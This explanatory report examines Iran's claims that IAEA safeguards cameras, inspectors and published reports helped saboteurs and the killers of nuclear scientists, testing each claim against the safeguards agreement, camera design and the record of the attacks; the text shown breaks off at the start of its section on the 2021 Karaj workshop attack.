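# Iran's claims that IAEA monitoring aided sabotage and leaked intelligence

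## How the IAEA monitored Iran's nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Iran accepted its inspections in 1974 but now accuses the agency of helping Iran's enemies. It alleges that IAEA cameras may have guided saboteurs, that inspectors spied, that names leaked, and that the agency's reports gave attackers information and an excuse. How plausible each charge is depends on what the agency could see at a site, what its equipment recorded and who held the recordings.

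### The legal layers

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's took effect on 15 May 1974. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974), better known as INFCIRC/214, requires Iran to accept checks on all its nuclear material for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes into weapons. The main method is bookkeeping, in which Iran keeps accounts of its material and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. Cameras and seals are "important complementary measures" that preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened to an item or a place between two inspections. The agreement binds Iran for as long as it stays in the treaty.

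The safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, so it gives the agency little authority over a workshop that makes machine parts and contains no uranium. Two later agreements filled this gap. The Additional Protocol, which Iran applied provisionally from 16 January 2016, requires wider declarations and lets inspectors visit places beyond the usual inspection points. The 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), came into operation the same day and allowed inspectors into the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow on any day they asked. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, so under the JCPOA the agency's cameras and seals also covered stored centrifuges and the manufacture of their spinning parts, the rotor tubes and bellows. Iran also let the agency track its uranium ore concentrate and heavy water.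 The IAEA's quarterly report of 23 February 2021, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, put the cost of the protocol and JCPOA work at €9.2 million a year.

The layers differ in legal force. When Iran announced in February 2021 that it would stop applying the protocol and the JCPOA measures, it called all of them "voluntary transparency measures". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, disputed this for one item on Iran's list, modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new nuclear facilities. He wrote that this rule is part of the 1974 safeguards agreement and that Iran cannot suspend it alone. He was alarmed at the loss of the other measures but did not make the same legal claim about them. The cameras over centrifuge manufacturing, which feature in Iran's most specific accusation, belonged to the JCPOA layer. Iran therefore did not need to allege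 spying to end that surveillance, since ending it would not obviously breach the safeguards agreement.

### The arrangement of February 2021

Iran stopped implementing the protocol and the JCPOA measures on 23 February 2021, under a law its parliament had passed in December 2020. Two days earlier, Grossi had met Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), in Tehran to settle on a stopgap. In their published joint statement, they agreed that Iran would keep implementing the safeguards agreement in full and that the agency would continue "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months under a technical annex, which stayed secret.

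The AEOI explained the terms the same day in a statement carried by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran, IAEA reach 'temporary bilateral technical understanding'*, 2021). Recordings from the monitoring equipment would stay only in Iran, without IAEA access. If the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, Iran would hand over the recordings. Otherwise, it would erase them permanently. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, described the terms in the same way. *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire* (Murphy, 2021), a Reuters report, quotes the IAEA's description of a "black-box-type system", in which the equipment keeps collecting data that the agency cannot yet read.

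The three months ended without a deal on sanctions, and the two sides extended the arrangement. On 12 September 2021, Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the storage media that held their recordings. The removed media would stay in Iran, sealed by both the agency and the AEOI so that neither could open them without the other noticing. The agency could then hope to review an unaltered record later.

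The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), its last quarterly report of the year, dated 17 November, warned that repeated prolongation was becoming "a significant challenge" to restoring continuity of knowledge. The agency no longer knew how many rotor tubes and bellows Iran had made. It had verified the stock of enriched uranium in February, but could only estimate it at 2,489.7 kg on 6 November.

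Pictures taken before 23 February 2021 went to the IAEA in the normal way. Later pictures stayed in Iran, so they could help a foreign attacker only if someone copied them there or broke into the equipment. Inspectors lost daily access on request, but they still regularly visited the enrichment halls under the safeguards agreement, and Iran continued to give them long-term visas.

Access has since shrunk much further. Grossi told the IAEA's Board of Governors on 19 November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many facilities undamaged in the June attacks, but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). The Jerusalem Post wrote in 2026 that Grossi complained of an almost complete cut-off across 2025 and 2026, except for a visit to the Bushehr power plant. The two accounts are consistent only if access narrowed again after November, or if Grossi was speaking of the sites that matter most for weapons.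 The legal basis for monitoring has not lapsed, since the agency issued *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) on 4 June 2026 as a report under the 1974 agreement. According to All Israel News, the agency said in that report that it could give no information on the amount or location of Iran's enriched uranium.

### Inside an IAEA camera

The IAEA's equipment handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), describes an older family of digital cameras and its successor, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), which the agency planned to phase in between 2012 and 2020. The two generations work in similar ways. The agency's 2021 reports on Iran do not name the model in use there, but on that timetable the NGSS should have been standard by then.

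The NGSS camera's housing is designed to make any intrusion visible, though it does not keep a determined intruder out. Seals and special paint show whether anyone has opened the case, and a sealed core inside protects the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic keys. According to *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a set of training slides from the US government nuclear laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, tampering with the housing destroys the keys. An intruder who took the memory card would then have pictures that even the camera could no longer decrypt.

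A battery keeps the camera running if the site's power fails or somebody cuts it. A portable model in the older camera family could run for up to 100 days without outside power.

The cameras take still pictures, not video. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier 2016), an article in the agency's own magazine, gives intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, shorter in an enrichment plant and longer in a store where moving anything takes a crane. Stills save power and are easier to review. Inspectors set the interval so that at least two frames capture any moving object, which shows its direction. A spy would learn the layout of a room and the pattern of work in it from these pictures, but would not get a continuous view.

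The camera then adds a digital signature to each picture, using a private key that it alone holds to compute a short code from the image. If anyone later alters the image, the code no longer matches, which protects the agency against a host state that might doctor pictures of its facility. Next the camera encrypts the signed image with a standard cipher (AES, with a 128-bit key), so that only someone with the right key can view it. This protects the host against outsiders who might view the pictures, but the host also cannot check what the camera has recorded on its own premises without a key from the agency, which a distrustful host will dislike. According to the handbook, the NGSS allows the agency to share a camera with a state or another inspectorate, so it would be technically possible to give the host access.

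The fact that an American weapons laboratory teaches the camera's design is only weak evidence for Iran's suspicions, because a well-made cipher stays secure even when an opponent knows exactly how it works, as long as they don't have the keys. Knowing the design would be more useful to someone who wanted to build a doctored copy of the camera. The IAEA protects against that by controlling each unit from delivery onwards.

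The camera saves the encrypted pictures to a storage medium. In the older all-in-one model, this was a two-gigabyte card that held up to 150,000 images. At one picture a minute, it would fill in about 104 days, so a camera that nobody services eventually stops being useful. This is why the right to replace storage media mattered so much to the agency in September 2021.

Ordinarily, an inspector visits the site, checks the camera's seals and housing, replaces the full storage medium with an empty one and takes the recordings to a review station. Software there decrypts the images, checks their digital signatures and picks out frames that show movement, which inspectors compare with what the operator declared. The February 2021 arrangement interrupted this process between the removal of the storage medium and the review.

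### Whether any data left Iran electronically

Some of the agency's cameras send images to headquarters in Vienna without a courier. The handbook describes a remote mode in which a server at the site transmits them by telephone line, broadband or satellite. The NGSS can do the same "where allowed", so remote transmission depends on the host's permission. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, a web page of September 2014, appears to give the most recent public breakdown. It lists 1,250 cameras in 33 countries, of which about 420, or a third, had a remote connection to headquarters. Fournier counted more than 1,400 cameras in June 2016. Grossi put the number at 1,000 to 2,000 in December 2021, and no later worldwide total seems to be public.

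Grossi gave that range at a press conference that the IAEA (2021) had scheduled for 17 December, where he took a sample camera apart in front of journalists. According to The Jerusalem Post, he pointed out the battery and the data store, said that the camera was "not connected" to a general network or computer, and concluded, "Cyberattack is not possible." IANS's *IAEA showcases new surveillance cameras to be placed at Iran's nuclear site* (2021) reported that he also called the cameras commercially available and said that they would register if anyone opened them. Their commercial availability suggests that the agency had no secret device built for Iran, but it also means that a hostile service might buy the same model and study it.

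Grossi's statement that the cameras were "not connected" describes how they were installed, not what the model can do. The Sandia slides show NGSS cameras that communicate over internet protocol, feed a rack of recorders through an Ethernet switch and accept remote configuration, so the same type of camera can stand alone in one plant and report to headquarters from another. His statement is credible for the units in Iran, because Iran's own technicians could see whether a cable ran from a camera and could search for a radio signal. They could not check the contents of an encrypted card in the same way.

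The IAEA also used an on-line enrichment monitor, a detector on the pipes that measures the share of uranium-235 in the gas. Fournier reports that it was first used anywhere in the world at Natanz in January 2016, and that it can either store its readings or transmit them to headquarters in real time. Diplomats cited by Murphy in May 2021 also described "real-time" monitoring of enrichment levels in Iran. Neither statement establishes that readings were sent to Vienna, because an instrument can measure continuously and keep the results on site. The February 2021 report, which comes closest to settling this, records that Iran had continued to permit enrichment monitors and electronic seals that "communicate their status within nuclear sites to Agency inspectors", along with the automated collection of measurement recordings. The words "within nuclear sites" suggest a local link that inspectors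 read during visits.

That wording does not fully rule out a separate data link to Vienna between 2016 and 2021, and the agency has not clarified this in its quarterly reports. Probably no monitoring data left Iran electronically. This is even more likely after 23 February 2021, because from then on the agency reported having no access to data from the enrichment monitors or the electronic seals.

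### Confidentiality and who sees the data

Three sets of rules require the agency to keep information confidential. Article VII of its Statute forbids the director general and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" learned through their work. Under the staff regulations, that duty continues after an employee leaves. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement goes further and forbids the agency to pass information from its work in Iran to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. Staff members may see what their duties require, and the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-state governing body, may receive "specific information" only as far as the agency needs this to do its job.

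The agreement also gives Iran ways to protect itself. Under Article 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and Iran can insist that inspectors study sensitive design documents on Iranian premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. Article 9 lets Iran reject any inspector, at appointment or later, although the matter can go to the Board if repeated refusals impede inspections. Disputes over the agreement can go to arbitration. But Article 10 gives the agency's property immunity, so Iran may not simply open a camera it suspects.

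Recordings and measurements go to inspectors and to the safeguards staff who need them, but the agency's conclusions go into reports that reach a far larger audience. Iran set out its objections in a letter of 4 February 2021, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran's ambassador wrote that more than 1,000 people from all member states could read the reports on a restricted website called GovAtom, and that some of them no longer worked at their country's mission. He added that Western media often had the text before the Board met. He recalled that Iran had complained of such releases as early as September 2005, when it asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities".

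Parts of this complaint are justified. The Board released the report of 23 February 2021 to the public on 4 March, nine days after its date, and the November report after eight. Anyone could then read how many centrifuges of each type stood in which plant at Natanz, which building was to house the new research lines, and that a laboratory at Esfahan had made 3.6 grams of uranium metal. Iran also has a legal argument. Article 5 allows publication of "summarized information" on nuclear material if the Board decides so and "the States directly concerned agree thereto", and it is hard to call a count in grams a summary. The agency's counter-argument is that the UN Security Council asked it to verify Iran's commitments under the JCPOA and the Board authorised it to report on them. Iran's letter accepts that the agency must give both bodies regular updates. That duty does not amount to permission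 to publish. None of this establishes that an attacker ever relied on a report, and the letter cites no such case.

### Five routes and four questions

Monitoring could harm a host in five ways, and every accusation that Iran has made falls under at least one of them.

| Route | How the harm would come about | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment | A camera or sensor hides a transmitter or hostile code, or an outsider taps its data link | Sealed housing, the agency's checks on delivery, no network connection |
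| The recordings | Pictures or measurements reach a foreign service | Encryption and Article 5; since February 2021, storage inside Iran |
| The inspectors | An inspector passes on what he or she saw, or works for a foreign service | Iran's right to refuse inspectors, the staff rules |
| The published reports | A report, or an early leak of one, tells an attacker what stands where | The limits in Article 5, which Iran says the agency ignores |
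| The use of findings to justify an attack | A government cites the agency's conclusions as grounds for force | Nothing in the safeguards agreement |

The last route differs from the other four because an accurate, properly published finding can serve the purpose just as well as a leaked or dishonest one, so better locks on the cameras would not prevent it.

Three questions help to judge each case. The first is whether the route could have worked, given what the agency held at the time and where it held it. A picture that stayed on a sealed card in Iran, for example, could not have guided a planner abroad unless somebody broke the seal or the cipher. The second is whether there is evidence that the route did work, beyond the fact that the agency monitored the site. The agency monitored nearly every important nuclear site in Iran, so an attack on almost any of them would have hit a monitored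 site. The third is whether something else, such as an agent on the staff or a satellite, is enough to explain the attack. Finding such an explanation does not prove the accusation false, but it means the attack can be explained without it.

Iran's conduct helps show whether it believed the claim or used it as a pretext, but not whether the claim was true. A host that really feared the cameras would be expected to remove them first where the danger was greatest, press for a technical examination, and use its rights under Articles 8 and 9. Iran's terms of February 2021 look different. It offered to give the agency every recording if sanctions ended, though lifting sanctions would not have made the recordings any less useful to a saboteur. The offer does not prove that Iran's fears were invented, because a government might knowingly accept a security risk for a large enough economic gain. But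 it suggests that in the winter before the attack on the Karaj centrifuge workshop, Iran's leaders valued the recordings mainly for bargaining.

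## The killed scientists and the cut power lines, 2010 to 2020

Iran accused the agency of exposing people long before it made accusations about the agency's cameras. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins in Tehran killed four men who worked in or near the nuclear programme and wounded a fifth. Iranian officials said that the UN and its inspectors had helped the killers choose their targets, and in September 2012 the head of the AEOI suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the agency. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, died in an ambush in November 2020, and within days parliament voted to cut inspectors' access.

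Iranian officials often conflated two accusations. They said that the UN Security Council and the IAEA had published scientists' names, which anyone can check, and that inspectors had secretly passed names to a foreign intelligence service, which only evidence of a leak could support.

### The attacks

| Date | Target | Outcome | Earlier public naming by the UN or IAEA as a nuclear figure |
|---|---|---|---|
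| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, university physicist | Died in a bomb blast outside his house | None known |
| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari, university physicist | Died in a bomb attack | None known |
| 29 November 2010 | Fereydoun Abbasi, physicist | Survived a separate bomb attack with serious injuries | Security Council list, March 2007 |
| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad, electrical engineer | Died in a shooting | None known |
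| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, manager at Natanz | Died with his driver when a magnetic bomb exploded on their car | None known |
| 27 November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, defence ministry scientist | Died in an ambush outside Tehran | Security Council list, March 2007; IAEA report, November 2011 |

In January 2012, the Iranian news agency ISNA (2012) called Ahmadi Roshan the fourth scientist to die, while the Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012) counted five attacks in two years, a figure that includes the attempt on Abbasi.

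Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the killings. The United States condemned Ahmadi Roshan's death and denied any part in it, and an Israeli minister called the charge against his country "completely baseless", according to the Otago Daily Times. Many observers outside Iran also assume that Israel was responsible for most or all of the killings. If so, the question for the IAEA is whether Israel needed UN help to find these men.

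### The first accusations, in 2010 and 2011

Iran did not at first blame the UN. After the double attack of November 2010, its ambassador in New York, Mohammad Khazaee, wrote to the secretary-general and the Security Council (*Identical letters dated 10 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative*, United Nations, 2010). He blamed "certain quarters" that wanted to deprive Iran of nuclear energy. He did not mention inspectors or the sanctions list, which had included Abbasi for more than three years. If Iran had already believed that the list made Abbasi a target, it would have had good reason to say so to the Security Council, which had published the list.

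On 8 November 2011, the IAEA reported that Iran appeared to have worked on the design of a nuclear weapon. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, protested to Yukiya Amano, then its director general, that publishing scientists' names had "made them targets for assassination" (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). He also called the publication a breach of the safeguards agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists'*. The Jewish Chronicle reported that he reserved Iran's right to seek damages from the agency for any resulting injuries, and that much of the report had leaked to Western media before its release.

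Soltanieh wrote of "names", but the report named only one scientist, Fakhrizadeh, in connection with the suspected weapons work. It mentioned Abbasi only as the head of the AEOI who had written to the director general that May (copy circulated by the United Nations, 2011). Both men had been on the Security Council's public list since 2007, so the report revealed neither name. It appeared after four of the five attacks of 2010 to 2012 and did not mention the fifth target, Ahmadi Roshan.

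The legal complaint is weak for the same reason. The Security Council had published Fakhrizadeh's name four years earlier, so it was no longer confidential and Article 5 of the safeguards agreement did not protect it. Soltanieh had a better point about the other details in the report. It described Fakhrizadeh's place in an alleged weapons organisation, so the public could learn more about him from it than from his short entry on the sanctions list. Israel probably learned little, because the agency had drawn much of this material from the intelligence services of its member states.

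### Ahmadi Roshan and the alleged meeting with inspectors

A motorcyclist and his passenger killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, 32, by attaching a magnetic bomb to his car in Tehran traffic at 8:20 a.m. (Yurman, 2012, *Covert bombing kills another Iranian nuclear scientist*). Iran responded by sending letters to several UN and diplomatic bodies, while its officials publicly accused the inspectors.

Khazaee wrote to the UN the same day. Israel Hayom's *Iran urges UN to condemn assassination as 'act of terrorism'* quotes him calling the killings "cruel, inhumane and criminal acts of terrorism", in a passage that closely follows his letter of December 2010. Soltanieh wrote to the Vienna chairman of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. According to Trend's *Iran urges NAM act on nuclear scientist's murder* (2012), he asked the bloc to take measures to prevent the assassination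 of scientists.

On 17 January, Soltanieh also wrote to the chairman of the agency's Board of Governors, Gianni Ghisi of Italy. The agency circulated the letter, whose Spanish edition is titled *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (IAEA, 2012). In it, Soltanieh condemned the murder and asked the Board to take concrete steps against attacks on nuclear scientists. He did not accuse any inspector, mention a leaked name or ask for an investigation of the agency's staff.

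The public statements were much harsher. ISNA reported that Ramin Mehmanparast, the foreign ministry's spokesman, claimed on 12 January that the naming of scientists in UN resolutions was directly linked to the attacks on them. In the same article, ISNA stated that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. A day later, Mehmanparast said that people who came to Iran "under the pretext of inspecting" its facilities had given scientists' names to terrorist groups. The American blog emptywheel preserves this statement from Press TV and his promise to take the case to international bodies. Heshmatollah Falahatpisheh, a member of parliament, made a similar accusation in the newspaper Resalat, which Watching America translated.

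Mehmanparast had thus already made his charge public when Soltanieh wrote to the Board. The Board could have ordered an inquiry, so the letter was Iran's most obvious opportunity to have its accusation examined, but Iran did not use it. Iran may have had no evidence to present, or Soltanieh may have wanted a broad condemnation of the murder and feared that attacking the agency would lose him votes, or both.

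According to the Otago Daily Times, Eshagh al-Habib, Iran's deputy ambassador in New York, told a Security Council debate on 19 January that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors and that this "indicates" that UN agencies "may have played a role" in leaking information. *Security Council Presidential Statement Reaffirms Opposition to Exempting Perpetrators* (United Nations, 2012), the UN's summary of the debate, reports a broader claim, in which al-Habib spoke of a "high suspicion" that the killers had drawn on the Council's sanctions list and on IAEA interviews with the dead scientists. The summary does not mention the meeting with inspectors, but it is not an official record and may have omitted the remark.

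The agency replied the next day. Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, wrote, "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." The first claim is easy to check against the agency's reports, but the second is harder to assess because an inspector could have spoken to a manager at Natanz without anyone in Vienna remembering him. Iranian officials escort inspectors and arrange their meetings, so Iran was well placed to settle the matter by giving the date of the conversation and the names of those present. It appears never to have done so in public.

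Even a documented meeting between Ahmadi Roshan and an inspector would prove little. The killers had to know which car he used, when he left home and which way he drove. An inspector who met him at Natanz, more than 200 km from Tehran, might have learned his name, face and job, but would have had no obvious way to learn his route to work in Tehran. Somebody had to watch him there, and that person could also have found out who he was.

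Ahmadi Roshan's job suggests another way a foreign service could have noticed him. Al-Habib called him deputy head of the Natanz facility, but ISNA's *Iran calls for IAEA to condemn scientists' killing* (2012) describes him as its deputy for marketing. The commercial side of a plant under sanctions includes buying equipment abroad, sometimes through middlemen. Western and Israeli services watched that trade closely, and a buyer leaves his name with suppliers, banks and shippers. No public evidence shows that they found Ahmadi Roshan this way, but it would explain how they identified him without an inspector's help, even though he was on no UN list.

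### Where an attacker could have found the names

The Security Council began to name Iranians in resolution 1737 of December 2006, which froze the assets of people and companies in the nuclear and missile programmes. Its annex lists twelve individuals, including the head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. Resolution 1747 of March 2007 added more, including Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh. The entry for Abbasi describes him as a senior defence ministry scientist who worked closely with Fakhrizadeh. Such lists have to be public so that banks know whose accounts to freeze.

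Two of the six men attacked between 2010 and 2020, Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh, were on a UN list beforehand. The attackers must have had another source for the other four, and a service that could identify four unlisted men could presumably have identified Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh as well. Attackers working through the UN's lists would also probably have started with the people in charge of enrichment, but none of the twelve men in the annex to resolution 1737 was among the six.

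The governments behind the resolutions also knew the names before the Council did. Britain, France and Germany drafted resolution 1737 in consultation with the United States, and the annexes reflected what these governments already believed about the programme. Israel shares intelligence with several of them. The list may still have done harm by confirming a man's importance or making an attack on him seem more legitimate, but there is no evidence that the attackers learned anything new from it.

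Al-Habib's claim about interviews does not fit Fakhrizadeh, whose entry in resolution 1747 records that Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview him. Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari were professors who published research and attended meetings abroad, so colleagues and conference organisers knew them by name. Both had represented Iran in SESAME, an international physics project in Jordan to which Israel also belongs. Foreign intelligence services would still have had to find out whether the two men did secret work, but al-Habib gave no date for any interview in which an inspector might have learned this.

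Iran's own investigators blamed agents inside the country. In May 2012, the authorities hanged Majid Jamali Fashi for the murder of Ali-Mohammadi. State television had broadcast his confession months before his trial. On 5 August 2012, television showed 12 suspects confessing to roles in the attacks. Human Rights Watch reported that some of them said American, British and Israeli officers had trained them in camps near Tel Aviv, with help from the exiled opposition group Mojahedin-e Khalq.

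These confessions are poor evidence. Maziar Ebrahimi, one of the 12, told BBC Persian in 2019, after his release, that interrogators had tortured him until he confessed to crimes he had not committed. But the broadcasts do show that Iran's intelligence ministry wanted the public to believe in a network of recruits on motorcycles who took orders from abroad. A network like the one the ministry described could have identified and followed the victims without help from the IAEA.

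Israel's seizure of Iran's nuclear archive came too late to explain the attacks of 2010 to 2012. On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took paper files and discs on weapons work from around the turn of the century. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented part of the material on 30 April 2018 and told his audience to remember the name Fakhrizadeh. The files were his organisation's own records and gave the names and roles of many people who had worked under him. Israel later shared material from the archive with the IAEA, so in this case information about Iranian scientists passed from Israel to the agency, the reverse of what Iran alleges.

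Yasser Jebrayeeli, a senior manager at Iran's semi-official Fars news agency, later made a more modest charge. According to The Tower, he sent Amano a book, *Fire at Knowledge*, and a letter arguing that the IAEA's lax handling of member states' data had given Iran's enemies access to scientists' names and personal details. Such negligence is more plausible than a plot by inspectors, since many people handle the IAEA's information and governments do leak it. But Jebrayeeli would still have to identify a file containing, for example, Rezaeinejad's name and show that it had reached Israel before July 2011.

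### The explosions near Fordow

Abbasi recovered from his injuries and became head of the AEOI three months after the attempt on his life. On 17 September 2012, he addressed the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states. His speech, published as *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (2012), contains Iran's most detailed accusation against the agency to that point.

Abbasi said that on 17 August explosives had cut the power lines from the city of Qom to the Fordow plant, which lies inside a mountain. A power failure can wreck centrifuges by making them slow down out of control. Early the next morning, an inspector asked for an unannounced inspection. "Does this visit have any connection to that detonation?" Abbasi asked. He also asked who else could enter the plant so quickly to record the damage, and said that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have entered the agency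 and be making decisions there in secret.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian official suggests ‘saboteurs’ in U.N. nuclear agency* (2012) noted that Abbasi mentioned a similar attack on the power lines to Natanz but gave no date. He did not name the inspector or say what the inspector did at the plant. He also did not claim to have proof, and he said that Iran presumed the agency's staff innocent until proven guilty.

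The argument about Fordow depends entirely on timing. The safeguards agreement allows the agency to make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling, so some requests will follow an unusual event by chance. Abbasi did not say how often inspectors made such requests. If they made one a week on average, the chance of a request on any given day would be about 14%, and if they made one a month, about 3%.

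The second attack raises these odds. If Natanz received requests at the same rate, the chance that at least one of the two attacks would come a day before a request is 1 − (6/7)², or about 27%, for weekly requests, and roughly 7% for monthly ones. Iran was also looking back over several years of sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm and tampered vacuum equipment. Each additional incident made it more likely that an inspection would closely follow one of them. It was reasonable to ask about the timing at Fordow, but it is weak evidence of a plot.

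It is also unclear why a plot would involve such a request, since a saboteur inside the agency would have good reason to stay away the morning after the explosion. Even if the agency had already heard of the power cut, it could have had an innocent motive, because inspectors would want to check that their equipment was still working. Abbasi was right that few outsiders can see into an underground plant, but a foreign service with an agent among the plant's own staff would not have needed the inspector.

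The attackers also did not need an infiltrated inspector to learn whether they had succeeded. On 30 August, 13 days after the explosion, the agency issued its regular report on Iran, with figures for centrifuges and enriched uranium. Abbasi complained about such figures in the same speech, and said that the attackers had learned of their failure from the agency's published reports. If they could learn this from a public document within two weeks, a secret agent in the inspectorate would have saved them only a little time.

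His complaint about the reports is stronger than the one about the inspector. The agency truthfully reported the number of machines, the amount of uranium and the remaining enrichment of the waste gas, so anyone who had sabotaged Natanz could see the effect. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, used the agency's figures to estimate that Stuxnet might have put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action. Israel and the United States, widely believed to have created the worm, could have made the same calculation.

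Iran's mission in Vienna also raised this objection in an explanatory note of September 2012, later published in *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2013). It protested the release of centrifuge counts and production figures, and complained that ISIS had posted the latest report, with its own calculations, almost as soon as the agency issued it. The mission concluded that ISIS had "real time access" to confidential safeguards information. The speed of publication suggests that a government or an official passed on the report early, but not that ISIS could see the agency's raw data.

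Abbasi's conduct on this point is consistent with sincere fear. By his account, he raised the matter with Amano and two of his deputies on 20 May 2012, months before the explosion near Fordow, and showed them a device with explosives hidden inside. He asked the agency to stop publishing such details, a remedy that matched the danger he described. He also had personal reasons to take sabotage seriously. But he used the agency's figures when they suited him. In the same speech, he cited its latest report as proof that Fordow had started up four more groups of centrifuges.

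A few days later, the newspaper al-Hayat quoted Abbasi as saying that Iran had sometimes given out false information to protect its nuclear programme, because it had to mislead foreign spies. The remark damages his credibility as a witness, and journalists treated it as an admission that Iran had lied to the IAEA. It is unclear from the quote who received the false information or what it concerned. If some of it went to the agency, Iran broke its duty to report accurately, and outsiders would need more than Abbasi's word for the explosion and the inspector's request. But the remark is also consistent with a genuine belief that hostile services could read what Iran told the agency.

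Amano met Abbasi on the day of the speech. Afterwards, the IAEA (2012) issued a statement about negotiations over the suspected weapons work, on which Amano promised "continued dialogue". Abbasi had seemed to invite an inquiry into infiltrators, but none followed, and Iran does not seem to have formally requested one.

### The killing of Fakhrizadeh and the December 2020 law

Fakhrizadeh was killed on 27 November 2020 on a road near Absard, a town east of Tehran. Iranian officials later said that the attackers had used a remote-controlled machine gun. The attackers needed to know when his car would pass, and IAEA inspectors had no professional reason to know about the journey.

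In its first letter to the UN, sent the same day, Iran cited "serious indications of Israeli responsibility". It first claimed in 2025 that captured documents prove the agency passed scientists' names to Israel. Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020) reports that on 4 December, in the week after the killing, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained about the agency because Reuters had obtained a confidential report on plans for three more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz. The leak was real, but information about centrifuges could not have helped anyone carry out the ambush.

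On 1 December, four days after the killing, parliament passed the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect the Interests of the Iranian Nation. The Guardian Council, which reviews all Iranian legislation, approved it the next day. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy but could not stop it.

Conservative members had drafted the bill before Fakhrizadeh was killed, so his death cannot have been the reason for it. The bill was already before parliament in early November, and was a response to the sanctions that the United States had reimposed after leaving the nuclear deal in 2018. The killing did make the bill harder to oppose, since any member who voted against it that week would have seemed to be letting the murder go unanswered. The bill's supporters had a large majority and might have passed it anyway, but probably not so quickly.

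The law required the AEOI to enrich uranium to 20%, produce at least 120 kg of it a year, install more advanced centrifuges and build a uranium metal plant. It also gave the remaining parties to the nuclear deal two months to restore Iran's banking ties and oil sales. If they failed, the government had to limit inspections by ending its application of the Additional Protocol and the other voluntary measures. This deadline led to the stopgap arrangement of February 2021.

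If lawmakers had believed that inspectors helped to kill Fakhrizadeh, they would hardly have let the same inspectors continue for another two months, or indefinitely if oil sales resumed. They could have demanded an investigation, restricted contact between inspectors and scientists, or told the government to reject particular inspectors under Article 9. The law instead used access to bargain for relief from sanctions, as its title suggests. The killing was at most a pretext for cutting inspections, and it mainly sped up an existing plan.

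### A verdict on each claim

| Iran's claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The UN's sanctions lists exposed scientists to attack | True that the lists named Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh. Four of the six targets were not on them, and no evidence shows that the attackers used them. |
| The IAEA's report of November 2011 made scientists into targets | Mostly wrong. The report added detail about Fakhrizadeh but named no victim whom the UN had not already listed. |
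| Inspectors passed on Ahmadi Roshan's name | Possible but unsupported. Iran has published no date for the meeting and no inspector's name. |
| Saboteurs inside the agency had a link to the explosion near Fordow | Unsupported. Chance could explain the timing of the inspection request. |
| Published reports helped saboteurs to measure their success | Plausible. The figures were useful for this purpose, though nobody has shown that an attacker relied on them. |
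| Fakhrizadeh's killing justified the cut in inspections | Not supported. Lawmakers had drafted the cut earlier and tied it to sanctions. |

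## The attack on the Karaj centrifuge workshop in 2021

Iran's most specific accusation about the IAEA's equipment concerns a workshop in Karaj, a city about 40 km north-west of Tehran. The Iran Centrifuge Technology Company, known as TESA, made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges there, and four IAEA cameras recorded the work. An attack damaged the building on 23 June 2021, and Iran then removed the cameras. In October, Iran told the agency that Iranian investigators were looking into whether the attackers had used the cameras. It did not let the agency install new ones until the end of December.

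### The attack and the four cameras

Iran at first claimed to have prevented the attack. On 24 June, Nournews, a news agency close to Iran's Supreme National Security Council, reported that security forces had foiled an act of sabotage against an AEOI building in Karaj. Satellite images published in July by the analysis firm The Intel Lab contradicted this. Israel Hayom's *Iran blames Israel for 'terrorist' attack on Kharaj City centrifuge parts plant* describes them as showing about 45 metres of the workshop's roof missing and black marks that suggest a fire. Iran could hardly ask how the attackers had succeeded while it denied that they had, which may partly explain why its accusation against the cameras came so late.

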